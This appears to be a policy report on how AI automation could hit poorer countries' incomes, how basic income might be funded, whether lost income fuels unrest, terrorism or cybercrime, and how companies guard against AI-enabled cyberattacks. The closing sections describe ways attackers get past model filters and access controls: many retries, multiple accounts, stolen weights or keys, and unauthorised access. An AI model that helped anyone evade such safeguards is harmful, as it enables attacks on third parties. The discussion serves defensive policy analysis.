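The evidence for these gains is still thin, and access to AI is limited. The *World Development Report 2026* found that only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet. According to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence*, about 5% of people use AI in many low-income countries, compared with two in three in some rich ones.

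For the past half-century, many poorer countries have been catching up with rich ones. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could reverse this, but also estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. Both could be true, because a country can grow faster than before and still fall further behind richer ones. For lost income to cause unrest, people would have to become poorer in absolute terms, and UNDP's warning does not go that far.

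The people most likely to become poorer live in countries that already sell routine services and factory goods. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation by UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries that face job losses without enough public money to soften them. The poorest farming countries have fewer such jobs to lose, so their bigger risk is that factories and call centres never open there.

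### A dollar a day in the Central African Republic

Goertzel asked who would pay for a basic income in the Central African Republic. The World Bank's figures for 2024 give the country about 5.33 million people and a GDP of about $2.75 billion. One dollar a day for everyone would cost:

5.33 million × $1 × 365 = $1.95 billion a year

| Compared with | Approximate size per year | Cost of a dollar a day |
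|---|---|---|
| GDP | $2.75 billion | 71% of it |
| Tax revenue (about 8% of GDP) | $220 million | Almost nine times as much |
| Foreign aid in the early 2020s | $700 million | Almost three times as much |

The government can't pay this. More than half of the population is under 18, so paying only adults would cut the cost by about half, but the remaining cost would still be more than four times the tax revenue. Redirecting all foreign aid would not be enough either, and it would close clinics and end food deliveries that people depend on.

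A dollar there buys roughly what $2.50 would buy in the United States. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, measured in the same way, so the payment alone would leave a person just below it. Together with what most families already grow or earn, the payment would lift many of them above the line.

But most people in the Central African Republic would need the money even without automation. The country has very few call centres or export factories, and most of its people live by farming. Goertzel's picture of subsistence farmers who can't afford antibiotics already describes the country. AI could still make things worse, for example if donors facing unemployment at home cut their aid, or if relatives abroad lost their jobs and could no longer send money.

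Countries with more jobs to lose can also afford to replace more of the lost income. Suppose the Philippine outsourcing industry lost half of its revenue and half of its workers. Paying the 950,000 people who lost their jobs about $12 a day, roughly the minimum wage in Manila, would cost $4.2 billion a year. If government revenue fell in proportion to the lost output, the government would also lose $3.3 billion in revenue. The total of $7.5 billion is about a tenth of what the government collects. This would be a severe budget crisis, but the government could get through it by borrowing or raising taxes, at least if other industries did not fail at the same time.

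### What cash did in Kenya

The best evidence on what a basic income would do comes from Kenya, where the American charity GiveDirectly is running the largest trial so far. Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Faye and colleagues reported its early results in *Universal Basic Income* (2023). The trial covers 295 villages. In 44, every adult receives about 75 cents a day for 12 years. In 80, adults received the same daily amount for two years, and in 71 they received about $500 in a single payment. The remaining 100 received nothing, for comparison.

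After about two years, recipients were not working less overall, though some had left paid work to run small businesses. People ate better and were less depressed, and the researchers found no increase in drinking. Those who expected 12 years of payments, and those who got the money all at once, started more businesses than those who expected two years of payments. Many of the long-term recipients joined savings clubs, whose members take turns receiving the whole pot. This turned their small payments into a sum large enough to invest.

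This suggests that a monthly payment is worth more if it is promised for the long term than if it is set to end early. A basic income for the transition period would be set to end early, though perhaps on an unknown date. Recipients who expected superintelligence to bring abundance within three years might also see little point in opening a shop.

Giving money to a whole region need not raise prices much. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in Kenya, and at their peak these transfers equalled about 15% of the local economy. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), a separate study of the charity's work there by Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues, found that prices rose by only about 0.1% and that each dollar led to about $2.50 of extra local spending and income.

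A dollar a day in the Central African Republic would be almost five times as large relative to the economy. Prices would probably rise more there too, because Kenyan shops could order more goods from the next town, and bad roads and armed groups make that much harder in the Central African Republic. GiveDirectly would also have trouble delivering the money, since it sends payments by phone and many people in low-income countries don't own one. In neighbouring Congo, it found that some of its staff had helped steal about $900,000 meant for recipients.

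In both studies, recipients also kept their farms and jobs, so the cash added to their income rather than replacing lost wages. Seventy-five cents a day helps a farming family a good deal, but it would not cover the rent of a former call-centre worker in Manila.

### A windfall clause

Outside money would have to cover nearly all of the cost in the poorest countries. Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed one source in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The promise costs little today because any one company is unlikely to earn such profits, so supporters hope companies will sign before they know which of them will.

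In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, the company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It then pays 1% of the profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is about $110 trillion, which gives these payments:

| Company's yearly profit | Share of world output | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| $110 billion | 0.1% | $0 |
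| $550 billion | 0.5% | $4.4 billion |
| $1.1 trillion | 1% | $9.9 billion |
| $2.2 trillion | 2% | $229.9 billion |

Under its clause, a company with $550 billion in profits would pay twice what it would take to give everyone in the Central African Republic a dollar a day. But about 650 million people live in low-income countries, and giving all of them a dollar a day would cost about $237 billion a year. One company's profits would have to reach about 2% of world output before its clause could cover that, and millions of people could lose their jobs long before then.

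The windfall might also never appear. If several companies and free open-weight models can all do a call centre's work, competition will keep prices low. Most of the savings will then go to the businesses that used to hire the workers, and no AI company will reach the threshold.

No leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything beyond that would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025, OpenAI dropped the cap and instead gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. The nonprofit promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, but did not promise a basic income for poorer countries.

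### Sharing benefits between countries

Claire Dennis and colleagues discuss agreements between governments in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). Countries with advanced AI could share computing power, access to AI systems or money. Computing power and access are easier to agree on because they cost the giver less and create future customers. They would help a clinic or a tax office, but families that have lost their income need money to buy food.

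The most concrete plan comes from the United Nations, whose secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build AI skills, data and computing power. In 2024, governments agreed only to consider voluntary ways to fund such work. If the full $3 billion were handed out as cash instead, it could pay everyone in the Central African Republic a dollar a day for about 18 months. Split among the roughly 3.7 billion people in all poorer countries, it would come to a single payment of about 80 cents each.

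A recent experiment with voluntary payments started badly. The UN's Cali Fund, which opened in 2025, asks companies that profit from genetic data to contribute 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue to protect nature, but its first contribution was $1,000.

### Taxing AI companies

Taxes have the advantage that companies can't decline to pay them. The simplest option is for each country to tax AI sales to its own residents, but this raises very little where few people buy AI. Suppose 5% of people in the Central African Republic each paid $20 a month for a subscription, which is far more than most could afford. Sales would be about $64 million a year, and a 10% tax would raise $6.4 million, or about 0.3% of the cost of giving everyone in the country a dollar a day.

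Korinek and Stiglitz propose global tax rules instead. A multinational company can move its profits to a country with low taxes by charging its own subsidiaries artificial prices. Governments could prevent this by dividing the company's worldwide profit between countries according to a formula. But a formula based only on sales would assign most of the profit to rich countries, where most sales are made.

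In 2021, more than 130 countries took a partial step by agreeing that large multinationals should pay a tax of at least 15% everywhere. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that this would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year. But in January 2026 the United States won an exemption from the main rules for companies based there, and most leading AI companies are American. The money also goes to national governments, mostly in rich countries, which have no duty to pass any of it on.

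Another part of the 2021 agreement would have let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits where their customers live. The OECD expected it to raise $17 billion to $32 billion a year worldwide. It has not come into force, and the United States rejected the agreement in 2025.

That leaves ordinary foreign aid, paid for by taxes in rich countries. The main donors gave $212 billion in 2024, or 0.33% of their national income, and have given less since. The United Nations has asked them for 0.7% since 1970, a target most of them accepted decades ago. Meeting it in 2024 would have provided another $238 billion, almost exactly enough to give everyone in low-income countries a dollar a day. Rich countries could therefore pay for Goertzel's basic income by meeting the target, even without any growth from AI.

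Goertzel recognizes that the main obstacle is unwillingness rather than a lack of money. He told Fox News (Lanum) that the answer was to transfer wealth from rich countries to poor ones, and that "nobody wants to do that". He expects voters in rich countries to win a basic income, but those voters might press their politicians to keep the money at home, and Central Africans can't vote in American elections to counter that pressure.

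Even citizens of rich countries may not be able to count on a basic income. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but disastrous future in which AI's wealth is concentrated in a few companies, mainly in the United States and China. In this future, once machines can do the work and the fighting, their owners no longer need a healthy, educated population, so they lose their reason to support a basic income anywhere.

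Korinek and Stiglitz say they would "greatly welcome" a basic income that covered everyone in the world equally. They argue that rich countries have a selfish reason to share, because poorer countries may turn against trade if they see it only as a way for others to take their money. No rich government has committed to a basic income for the Central African Republic.

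## Whether lost income leads to unrest and terrorism

If nobody replaces the income that automation takes from poorer countries, people there might protest, join a rebellion, turn to terrorism or live off cybercrime. Income matters much more for some of these choices than for others, although Goertzel groups them together as one "big mess". They also differ in risk, since joining a march takes an afternoon and joining a rebellion can get someone killed.

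### Rain, coffee and civil war

The best evidence that lost income causes violence comes from research on civil wars. Poor countries have more of them, but war also makes countries poor, so just comparing poor countries with rich ones can't separate cause from effect.

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall to get around this problem in a study of 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. A dry year cuts incomes because farmers in the median African country irrigate only 1% of cropland, and war doesn't cause drought. When dry weather lowered economic growth by five percentage points, the chance of civil conflict the next year rose by more than 12 percentage points, an increase of about half. They counted a conflict if fighting between a government and an armed group caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The effect was about as large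 in richer and more democratic African countries as in the others.

Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on that study, objected that it measured rainfall by the change from one year to the next. If a region that usually gets 1,000 millimetres of rain gets 1,250 one year and 1,000 the next, this counts as a 20% fall even though there has been no drought. Ciccone found that the original result came from conflicts that followed unusually wet years, and that newer data showed no link between rain and conflict. Satyanath and Miguel (2011), in *Re-examining Economics Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their finding holds for the amount of rain as well as the change. They accepted that rain has had less effect on African growth since 2000, which makes it a poor tool for studying recent wars.

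World prices offer another test of whether lost income leads to conflict, because most countries that export coffee or cotton can't control what buyers pay. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. Higher prices were associated with slightly shorter and less deadly wars.

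Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalyzed the same data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and reached a different conclusion. Bazzi and Blattman had combined each country's export prices into an index and updated each product's weight as exports changed. Trouble before a war can disrupt coffee exports, for example, which changes the index even if the price of coffee stays the same. When Ciccone kept the weights fixed, a fairly large rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) made a civil war about 30% less likely to start. A 2% annual chance, for example, would fall to 1.4%.

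Ciccone's case for fixed weights is convincing, but a result that disappears when researchers build the index differently is a weak basis for predicting AI's effects.

### Two reasons to fight

Lost income can make people more willing to fight because they have less to give up. Economists call this the opportunity cost of fighting. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009), in *Do Working Men Rebel?*, write the number of insurgents as:

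N · (1 − F(w))

Here N is the number of people who might fight, w is the wage for ordinary work, and F(w) is the share of them who would rather work at that wage than fight. Suppose 10,000 young men live in a district and 99% of them would rather work at $5 a day, so the rebels have 100 recruits. If the wage drops to $3 and only 97% would still rather work, the rebels have 300.

But lost income can also reduce violence, because armed groups often want money and a poorer district has less of it to steal. Economists call the incentive to fight for such wealth "rapacity."

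Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, found both effects in records of attacks in about 900 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Coffee needs many workers, so its price strongly affects wages. Oil needs few workers but brings in a lot of money, and armed groups took some of it by kidnapping executives, stealing from town budgets and drilling into pipelines.

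Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. In a 2009 draft, Dube and Vargas estimated that this led to 4% more guerrilla attacks and 7% more paramilitary attacks in the average coffee-growing municipality in Colombia, compared with places that grew none. Wages there also fell. Satellite images showed no extra planting of coca, so a switch to the drug trade doesn't explain the violence. When oil prices rose by 137%, paramilitary attacks increased by an extra 13% where companies produced oil and 27% where pipelines carried it.

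*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined 46 natural experiments and found that the pattern extends beyond Colombia. Higher farm prices reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil, and for minerals that people can dig up by hand, increased it. These effects cancelled out, so the paper found no overall effect of commodity prices on conflict.

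### What AI would do to recruitment

People who lost their jobs to AI would give up less income by fighting. Job losses would usually also leave less to steal, except in places with valuable minerals. In eastern Congo, armed groups already fight over mines. If demand from data centres pushed up the price of those minerals while machines replaced the miners, local people would have less income to lose by fighting and the mines would be more valuable to seize, much as if a Colombian town had faced a crash in coffee prices and a boom in oil prices at the same time.

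Lost income also weakens governments. Miguel and colleagues point out that poor states have weak armies and bad roads, which makes rebellions harder to put down. A government that lost tax revenue to automation would have less to spend on its army and roads. Bazzi and Blattman's results suggest that lost income might mainly prolong existing wars.

These studies are hard to apply to Goertzel's argument because they mostly concern farmers, and AI threatens few farmers' incomes directly. Clerks and call-centre staff in cities are the most likely to lose work. If the Philippines lost half of its outsourcing revenue, as in the earlier example, the loss would be about 4% of GDP, close to the shock that Miguel and colleagues studied. But their estimate comes from countries where most people farmed and armed groups recruited in the countryside, whereas former call-centre workers in Manila have no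 militia nearby offering a better wage.

City dwellers do react when their money buys less, though. IGC's *Food fights*, a summary of research on Africa, reports that higher world food prices reduce large-scale conflict in farming areas, where people sell food, and increase it in cities, where people buy it.

Higher unemployment does not always bring more violence, even where a rebellion is under way. Berman and colleagues compared districts in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines and found fewer attacks on government and allied forces where unemployment was higher. One possible reason is that armies buy information about insurgents, and poor people sell it more cheaply. Another is that checkpoints and blast walls block trade as well as attackers, so they may cause unemployment while reducing violence. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the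 idea that a shortage of willing fighters is what limits insurgencies.

### Who becomes a terrorist

Goertzel specifically named terrorism, and the evidence linking it to poverty is weaker. Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, examined the biographies of 129 members of Hezbollah's military wing who died between 1982 and 1994. About 28% had been poor, compared with 33% of Lebanese people of similar age, and 47% had attended secondary school or university, compared with 38%. The data are limited because the biographies revealed whether someone was poor in only 50 cases, and many of the men died attacking military posts rather than civilians. But Palestinian suicide bombers were also better off and better educated than their neighbours. A group of Israeli extremists who attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s included engineers, teachers and a combat pilot.

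Terrorist groups can often choose among applicants. One Hamas leader complained to a relief worker about "the hordes of young men who beat on our doors". Suppose a group has 20 places and 200 applicants, and picks the most educated. If mass unemployment raises the number of applicants to 2,000, the group still takes only 20, who are probably even better educated. The backgrounds of known terrorists therefore can't show whether poverty makes more people want to join. But they suggest that a group that already turns applicants away would not carry out many more attacks just because more people had lost their jobs.

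Interviews in Africa had different results. The UN Development Programme spoke to nearly 2,200 people in eight countries, including more than 1,000 former members of violent extremist groups. Its *Hope for better jobs eclipses religious ideology as main driver of recruitment* (2023) reported that a quarter of those who had joined voluntarily gave job opportunities as their main reason, compared with 17% who gave religion. But former members may prefer to say they needed work rather than that they believed in the cause, and millions of other Africans needed work and didn't join.

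Leipzig University's *Material grievances a stronger breeding ground for extremism than political beliefs* (2025), which covers 17 countries in the Balkans, the Middle East and Africa, takes a similar view and singles out youth unemployment. The researchers relied heavily on what people in communities at risk told them.

Both sets of findings can be true because they concern different kinds of group. The British government's *Drivers of Radicalisation Literature Review* found mixed evidence on poverty overall but accepted that economic factors matter for large violent groups in war zones. A group that holds territory, such as al-Shabaab in Somalia, competes with other employers for drivers, guards and tax collectors, whereas a cell that plans to bomb a foreign airport needs only a few committed people. Mass unemployment could make it much easier for groups that hold territory to recruit,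 mostly in countries where such groups already exist.

Studies also disagree partly because they define deprivation inconsistently, as Hertog, Arellano and colleagues argue in *Fifty shades of deprivation* (2024). A graduate who loses an office job to AI may still be richer than most of the country, but feel far more deprived than a farmer who never had such a job. *Economic Influences on Radicalisation*, a review by the British research centre CREST, reports that countries that spend more on welfare tend to have less terrorism. This fits Goertzel's argument for a basic income, but such countries differ in many other ways too.

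### How terrorists use AI

In 2025, officials mostly described terrorists using AI for propaganda and research. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said in an October speech that terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets. Europol's annual terrorism report, published in June, described extremists making propaganda with AI. American prosecutors said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in California in May had asked an AI chatbot about explosives. The explosion killed him and injured four other people.

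None of these accounts describes a terrorist group using AI for a destructive cyberattack, and few cases of cyberterrorism were recorded before AI. The Californian bomber did not come from a country that had lost its export jobs. His case is closer to Amodei's fear than to Goertzel's. If AI lets one person do work that used to require a team, terrorists will need fewer recruits, so the number of unemployed young men will matter less.

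### Idle programmers and cybercrime

Lost wages may have a stronger effect on cybercrime, most of which is theft. Krueger and Malečková note that people with low wages are more likely to commit property crimes, such as theft, while violent crime usually shows no link to economic opportunity.

Goertzel has made this argument about programmers. He told Info-Tech that he had opened an office in Addis Ababa in 2013. SingularityNET and a partner company had 25 AI developers and 40 or 50 interns in the city. In a video interview, *The biggest A.I. risks*, Goertzel said that young Ethiopians like them could hardly ever get jobs at companies such as Google or Tencent, mainly because they could not get visas. He warned that talented hackers across the developing world could choose to do "less pleasant things" if they can't fully enter the world economy. He proposed helping them sell their AI programs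 worldwide, which is also his company's business.

The geography of cybercrime partly supports him. For the World Cybercrime Index (2024), Miranda Bruce, Jonathan Lusthaus and colleagues asked 92 experts which countries were the main sources of several types of cybercrime. Russia came first, followed by Ukraine, China, the United States, Nigeria and Romania. Lusthaus, a sociologist who has interviewed many people involved in cybercrime, attributes its strength in Eastern Europe to good technical education combined with too few well-paid legal jobs. Leaked chats show that Conti, the gang that attacked Costa Rica, paid many of its staff roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a month, which a programmer with a better legal offer would have had little reason to accept.

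But many countries have underpaid programmers, and few became major centres of cybercrime. Russia's police have mostly left hackers alone as long as the hackers attacked foreigners. Nigeria ranks high mainly for scams that require little technical skill. The index is based on experts' impressions rather than counts of crimes, so it may miss newer centres.

AI also weakens Goertzel's argument because a model that can replace a programmer in a legal job can replace one in a gang too. Criminals might therefore no longer need out-of-work hackers, though they would still need people to open bank accounts, move money and talk to victims.

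In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminal gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. Many were educated, spoke several languages and had answered false job advertisements. Mass unemployment among office workers would give these gangs far more people to deceive.

### The protests of 2024 to 2026

Angry workers and students are more likely to march than to take up arms. Between late August and mid-October 2025, protests broke out in Indonesia, Morocco, Peru, Timor-Leste, Nepal and Madagascar, and the governments of Nepal and Madagascar fell. Réseau Bastille's *Un nouveau cycle de soulèvements populaires ?* (2026) places these protests in a longer wave that began in Sri Lanka in 2022. People often call them the Gen Z protests, after the generation born from about 1997.

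| Country | What set off the protests | Economy at about that time | What happened to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, 2022 | Shortages of fuel, food and medicine | Shrank by about 7% | President fled |
| Kenya, 2024 | Planned tax rises | Grew by about 5% | President withdrew the taxes and stayed |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Quotas for government jobs | Grew by about 4% | Prime minister fled |
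| Nepal, 2025 | Ban on social media platforms | Grew by about 5% | Prime minister resigned |
| Madagascar, 2025 | Power and water cuts | Grew by about 4% | President fled and the army took over |

Only Sri Lanka had suffered the kind of sudden loss of income that Goertzel expects. The other four economies were growing, though many young people benefited little. Réseau Bastille, a left-wing French network, blames the unrest on discredited rulers, rising inequality and a lack of opportunity. In Nepal, protesters were angry about corruption and shared pictures of politicians' children living in luxury. That corruption helps explain why a ban on apps could bring down the government in two days, which lost income alone would not explain.

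The link between jobs and unrest was clearest in Bangladesh, where the government reserved 30% of its jobs for descendants of people who had fought for independence. Secure jobs were so scarce that students protested over the quota. AI could make secure jobs scarcer by automating the private office work that graduates would otherwise do.

AI could also lead to unrest less directly, through government budgets. Kenya's government wanted about $2.7 billion in extra taxes, partly to pay its debts. A government that lost tax revenue because automation had cut its country's exports would face the same choice between raising taxes and cutting services, and either could lead to protests.

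Krueger and Malečková describe an older case that looks more like AI-driven job loss. Between 1985 and 1988, the real wages of Palestinian graduates fell by about 30%, while those of people with less education held steady or rose slightly. A mass uprising began in December 1987, and some economists suspect that the graduates' losses contributed to it. The next uprising, in 2000, also took place under Israeli occupation, but it began when unemployment had been falling and more people thought the economy was improving than getting worse.

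None of the five countries in the table slid into civil war in the months that followed. The protests have also brought little change so far, according to *Post-GenZ Protest* (Gutheil, Ronoh and Freischlad), which found that deeper reform was stalling in Kenya, Madagascar and Mozambique. Rich countries have had unrest too. *How Gen Z protests have spiralled across the world* (Misra, 2026) describes some of the worst riots in modern French history, which began with pupils angry about the state of their schools.

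### Whether unrest brings repression

Goertzel's chain ends with leaders using unrest as an excuse to crack down. Governments nearly always answer a serious challenge with some force, a pattern the political scientist Christian Davenport called the "law of coercive responsiveness" in a 2007 review of decades of research. *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?* (Dhar, 2026), an essay on a socialist website, cites estimates of 1,400 people killed in Bangladesh and at least 77 in Nepal.

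Force didn't save either government, and it can also create new enemies. According to the UNOG Newsroom, the press service of the UN's Geneva office, 48% of the voluntary recruits in the African interviews named an event that pushed them to join, and 71% of those cited a human rights abuse, often by state security forces. That is about 34% of all voluntary recruits, more than the quarter who gave jobs as their main reason, though one person could give both answers. A poor country could therefore fall into a cycle of repression and terrorism that would continue even if incomes recovered.

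In Goertzel's scenario, however, terrorism in poor countries leads to a crackdown in rich ones. Terrorist attacks do lead democracies to restrict freedoms. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. After gunmen killed 130 people in and around Paris in 2015, France declared a state of emergency that lasted almost two years. Police searched more than 4,000 homes without a judge's warrant, and the government put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest during a climate summit. When the state of emergency ended, parliament made some of the emergency powers permanent.

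These measures fell well short of a "fascist crackdown". Axel Dreher, Martin Gassebner and Lars-H. Siemers, in *Does Terrorism Threaten Human Rights?* (2010), studied 111 countries over three decades and found that terrorism reduced governments' respect for human rights, but not dramatically. AI could make future crackdowns harsher by making it cheap to watch everyone, which police could not do in 2015.

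The American and French measures also followed attacks at home. Sub-Saharan Africa had 48% of the world's terrorism deaths in 2021, and rich countries did not respond with emergency laws of their own. For Goertzel's scenario to happen, the attacks would have to reach rich countries, or a leader would have to persuade voters that distant attacks threatened them. Leaders who want an excuse for emergency measures may instead find it in unrest in their own country. In October 2026, French authorities imposed partial curfews because of the riots that had started with the pupils' protests.

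## Safeguards against AI-enabled attacks

Replacing lost incomes would not stop an intelligence service or an established criminal gang from launching cyberattacks. Defenders can try to keep capable AI away from such attackers, repair software before attackers find its flaws, and prepare to lose some systems anyway. Keeping AI from attackers protects the most people when it works, but attackers can switch to another model.

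### Keeping capable models from attackers

A company that runs its model only on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. It loses both powers over anyone who steals the model's weights, because the thief can run a private copy and remove the safeguards.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five levels of security. A company at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs, and one at level 5 could stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that no AI company could reach level 5 without years of work and government help.

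AI companies can make model weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave their servers, as Anthropic began doing in 2025. If the weights fill a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them takes more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic said at the time that its security standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company.

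Most attackers will try to use AI models through ordinary accounts. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also add filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the filters on the company's generally available models as conservative enough to block most cyber work.

Filters are never perfect, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. Someone who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent. Now suppose the company also monitors blocked requests, and each one has a one in ten chance of getting the account closed. The chance of getting an answer before the ban falls to about 9%. But with ten accounts it rises to 62%, so monitoring works much better if accounts are hard to get.

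Real attackers have bypassed safeguards in other ways. In both the 2025 espionage campaign and the theft of Mexican government data, Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts only after they had breached some of their targets. Nobody can cut off access this way when an attacker runs an open-weight model.

Strict filters also hinder honest users. If 100 out of a million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 99 of them but wrongly stops 1% of the rest, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests. Security staff are affected most because much of their work looks like an attack, so companies relax the filters for them after checking their identity.

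Anthropic has three levels of such access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* explains who can apply, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did on a test of 50 hacking tasks.

| Access | Who can apply | What it is for | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Everyday programming | 50 of 50 |
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, confirming flaws | 46 of 50 |
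| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks | 0 of 50 |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Not given |

With Red Team access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. At that level, the protection comes almost entirely from the vetting. Applicants have to show evidence of their security work and confirm that they do background checks. They also have to replace the keys that give programs access to the model at least every seven days, because anyone who stole a key could use the model as freely as the approved user. Anthropic keeps most participants' data to look for misuse.

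Vetting can also fail. According to Propelex, a security vendor, a group of Discord users got into Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still limiting access to a few dozen organisations.

### When stronger safeguards become mandatory

Several AI companies have decided in advance how good at hacking a model must be before they apply stronger protections. The table shows the rules they published in 2025.

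| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | Safeguards against misuse and theft before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model can attack hardened targets without human help | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, "Cyber Uplift Level 1" | The model helps enough with serious attacks to cause severe additional harm | Better weight security, and a written safety case before general release |
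| Anthropic | No fixed threshold, but the company investigates advanced hacking ability | The company considers staged release or different levels of access |

OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. Its 2025 rules required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since rated both Astra models Critical and released them, so it evidently decided that its safeguards were adequate.

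Google DeepMind also has an alert level below its threshold to give it time to prepare, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that level in 2025. This is a sensible precaution because AI abilities can jump suddenly, as they did in April 2026.

The companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold, and each threshold binds only the company that adopted it. GLM-5.3 would probably count as High under OpenAI's definition, but its developer published the weights. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though no fixed threshold required it to.

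### A head start for defenders

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it did not trust its safeguards enough to sell the model. It gave defenders access first so that they could repair their software during the adaptation buffer. In May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for models of this kind. *Has AI's 'ring of power' now appeared?* quotes a post in which Anthropic's researchers expected defenders to benefit more than attackers eventually, but warned that "the transitional period may be tumultuous regardless".

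Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of it and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the project admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them.

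OpenAI gave access to more people than Anthropic did, but to less powerful tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's release to a small group with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which lifts more restrictions for users who pass stricter identity checks.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how models at three levels of access respond to the same requests. When a user asked for a demonstration of how attackers could exploit a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and the version for verified defenders built one. When the user asked to try it on a live website, only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, agreed. OpenAI designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer hacking requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking.

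The example also shows the approach's weak point, which is that a model can't easily tell whether the user owns the website. The same test is a crime if they don't. OpenAI accepts that wider access depends on knowing who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

Both companies later found ways to help people without giving them direct access to the model. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies build GPT-5.5 into their products (Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026)). In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a similar arrangement. Customers of these products receive suggested patches or security alerts but can't ask the model to write an attack. This suits small organisations, but an attacker can still submit a copy of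 someone else's open-source program and use the resulting list of flaws.

A head start is also the main reply to the objection that open-weight models escape all these controls. Even if attackers will eventually get the capability, a delay helps if defenders use it. This delay was shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 came out in August.

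### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

According to Anthropic figures reported by The Hacker News, Glasswing's partners used their head start to find at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. People had so far rated more than 33,000 of these flaws as high or critical severity.

Far fewer fixes are visible. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update tracked the most serious flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in over 1,000 open-source projects.

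| Stage by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| They were real | 1,587 |
| They were real, and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report | About 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Maintainers received some reports that nobody had checked, because they had asked to receive them directly. Many projects depend on volunteers, who were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

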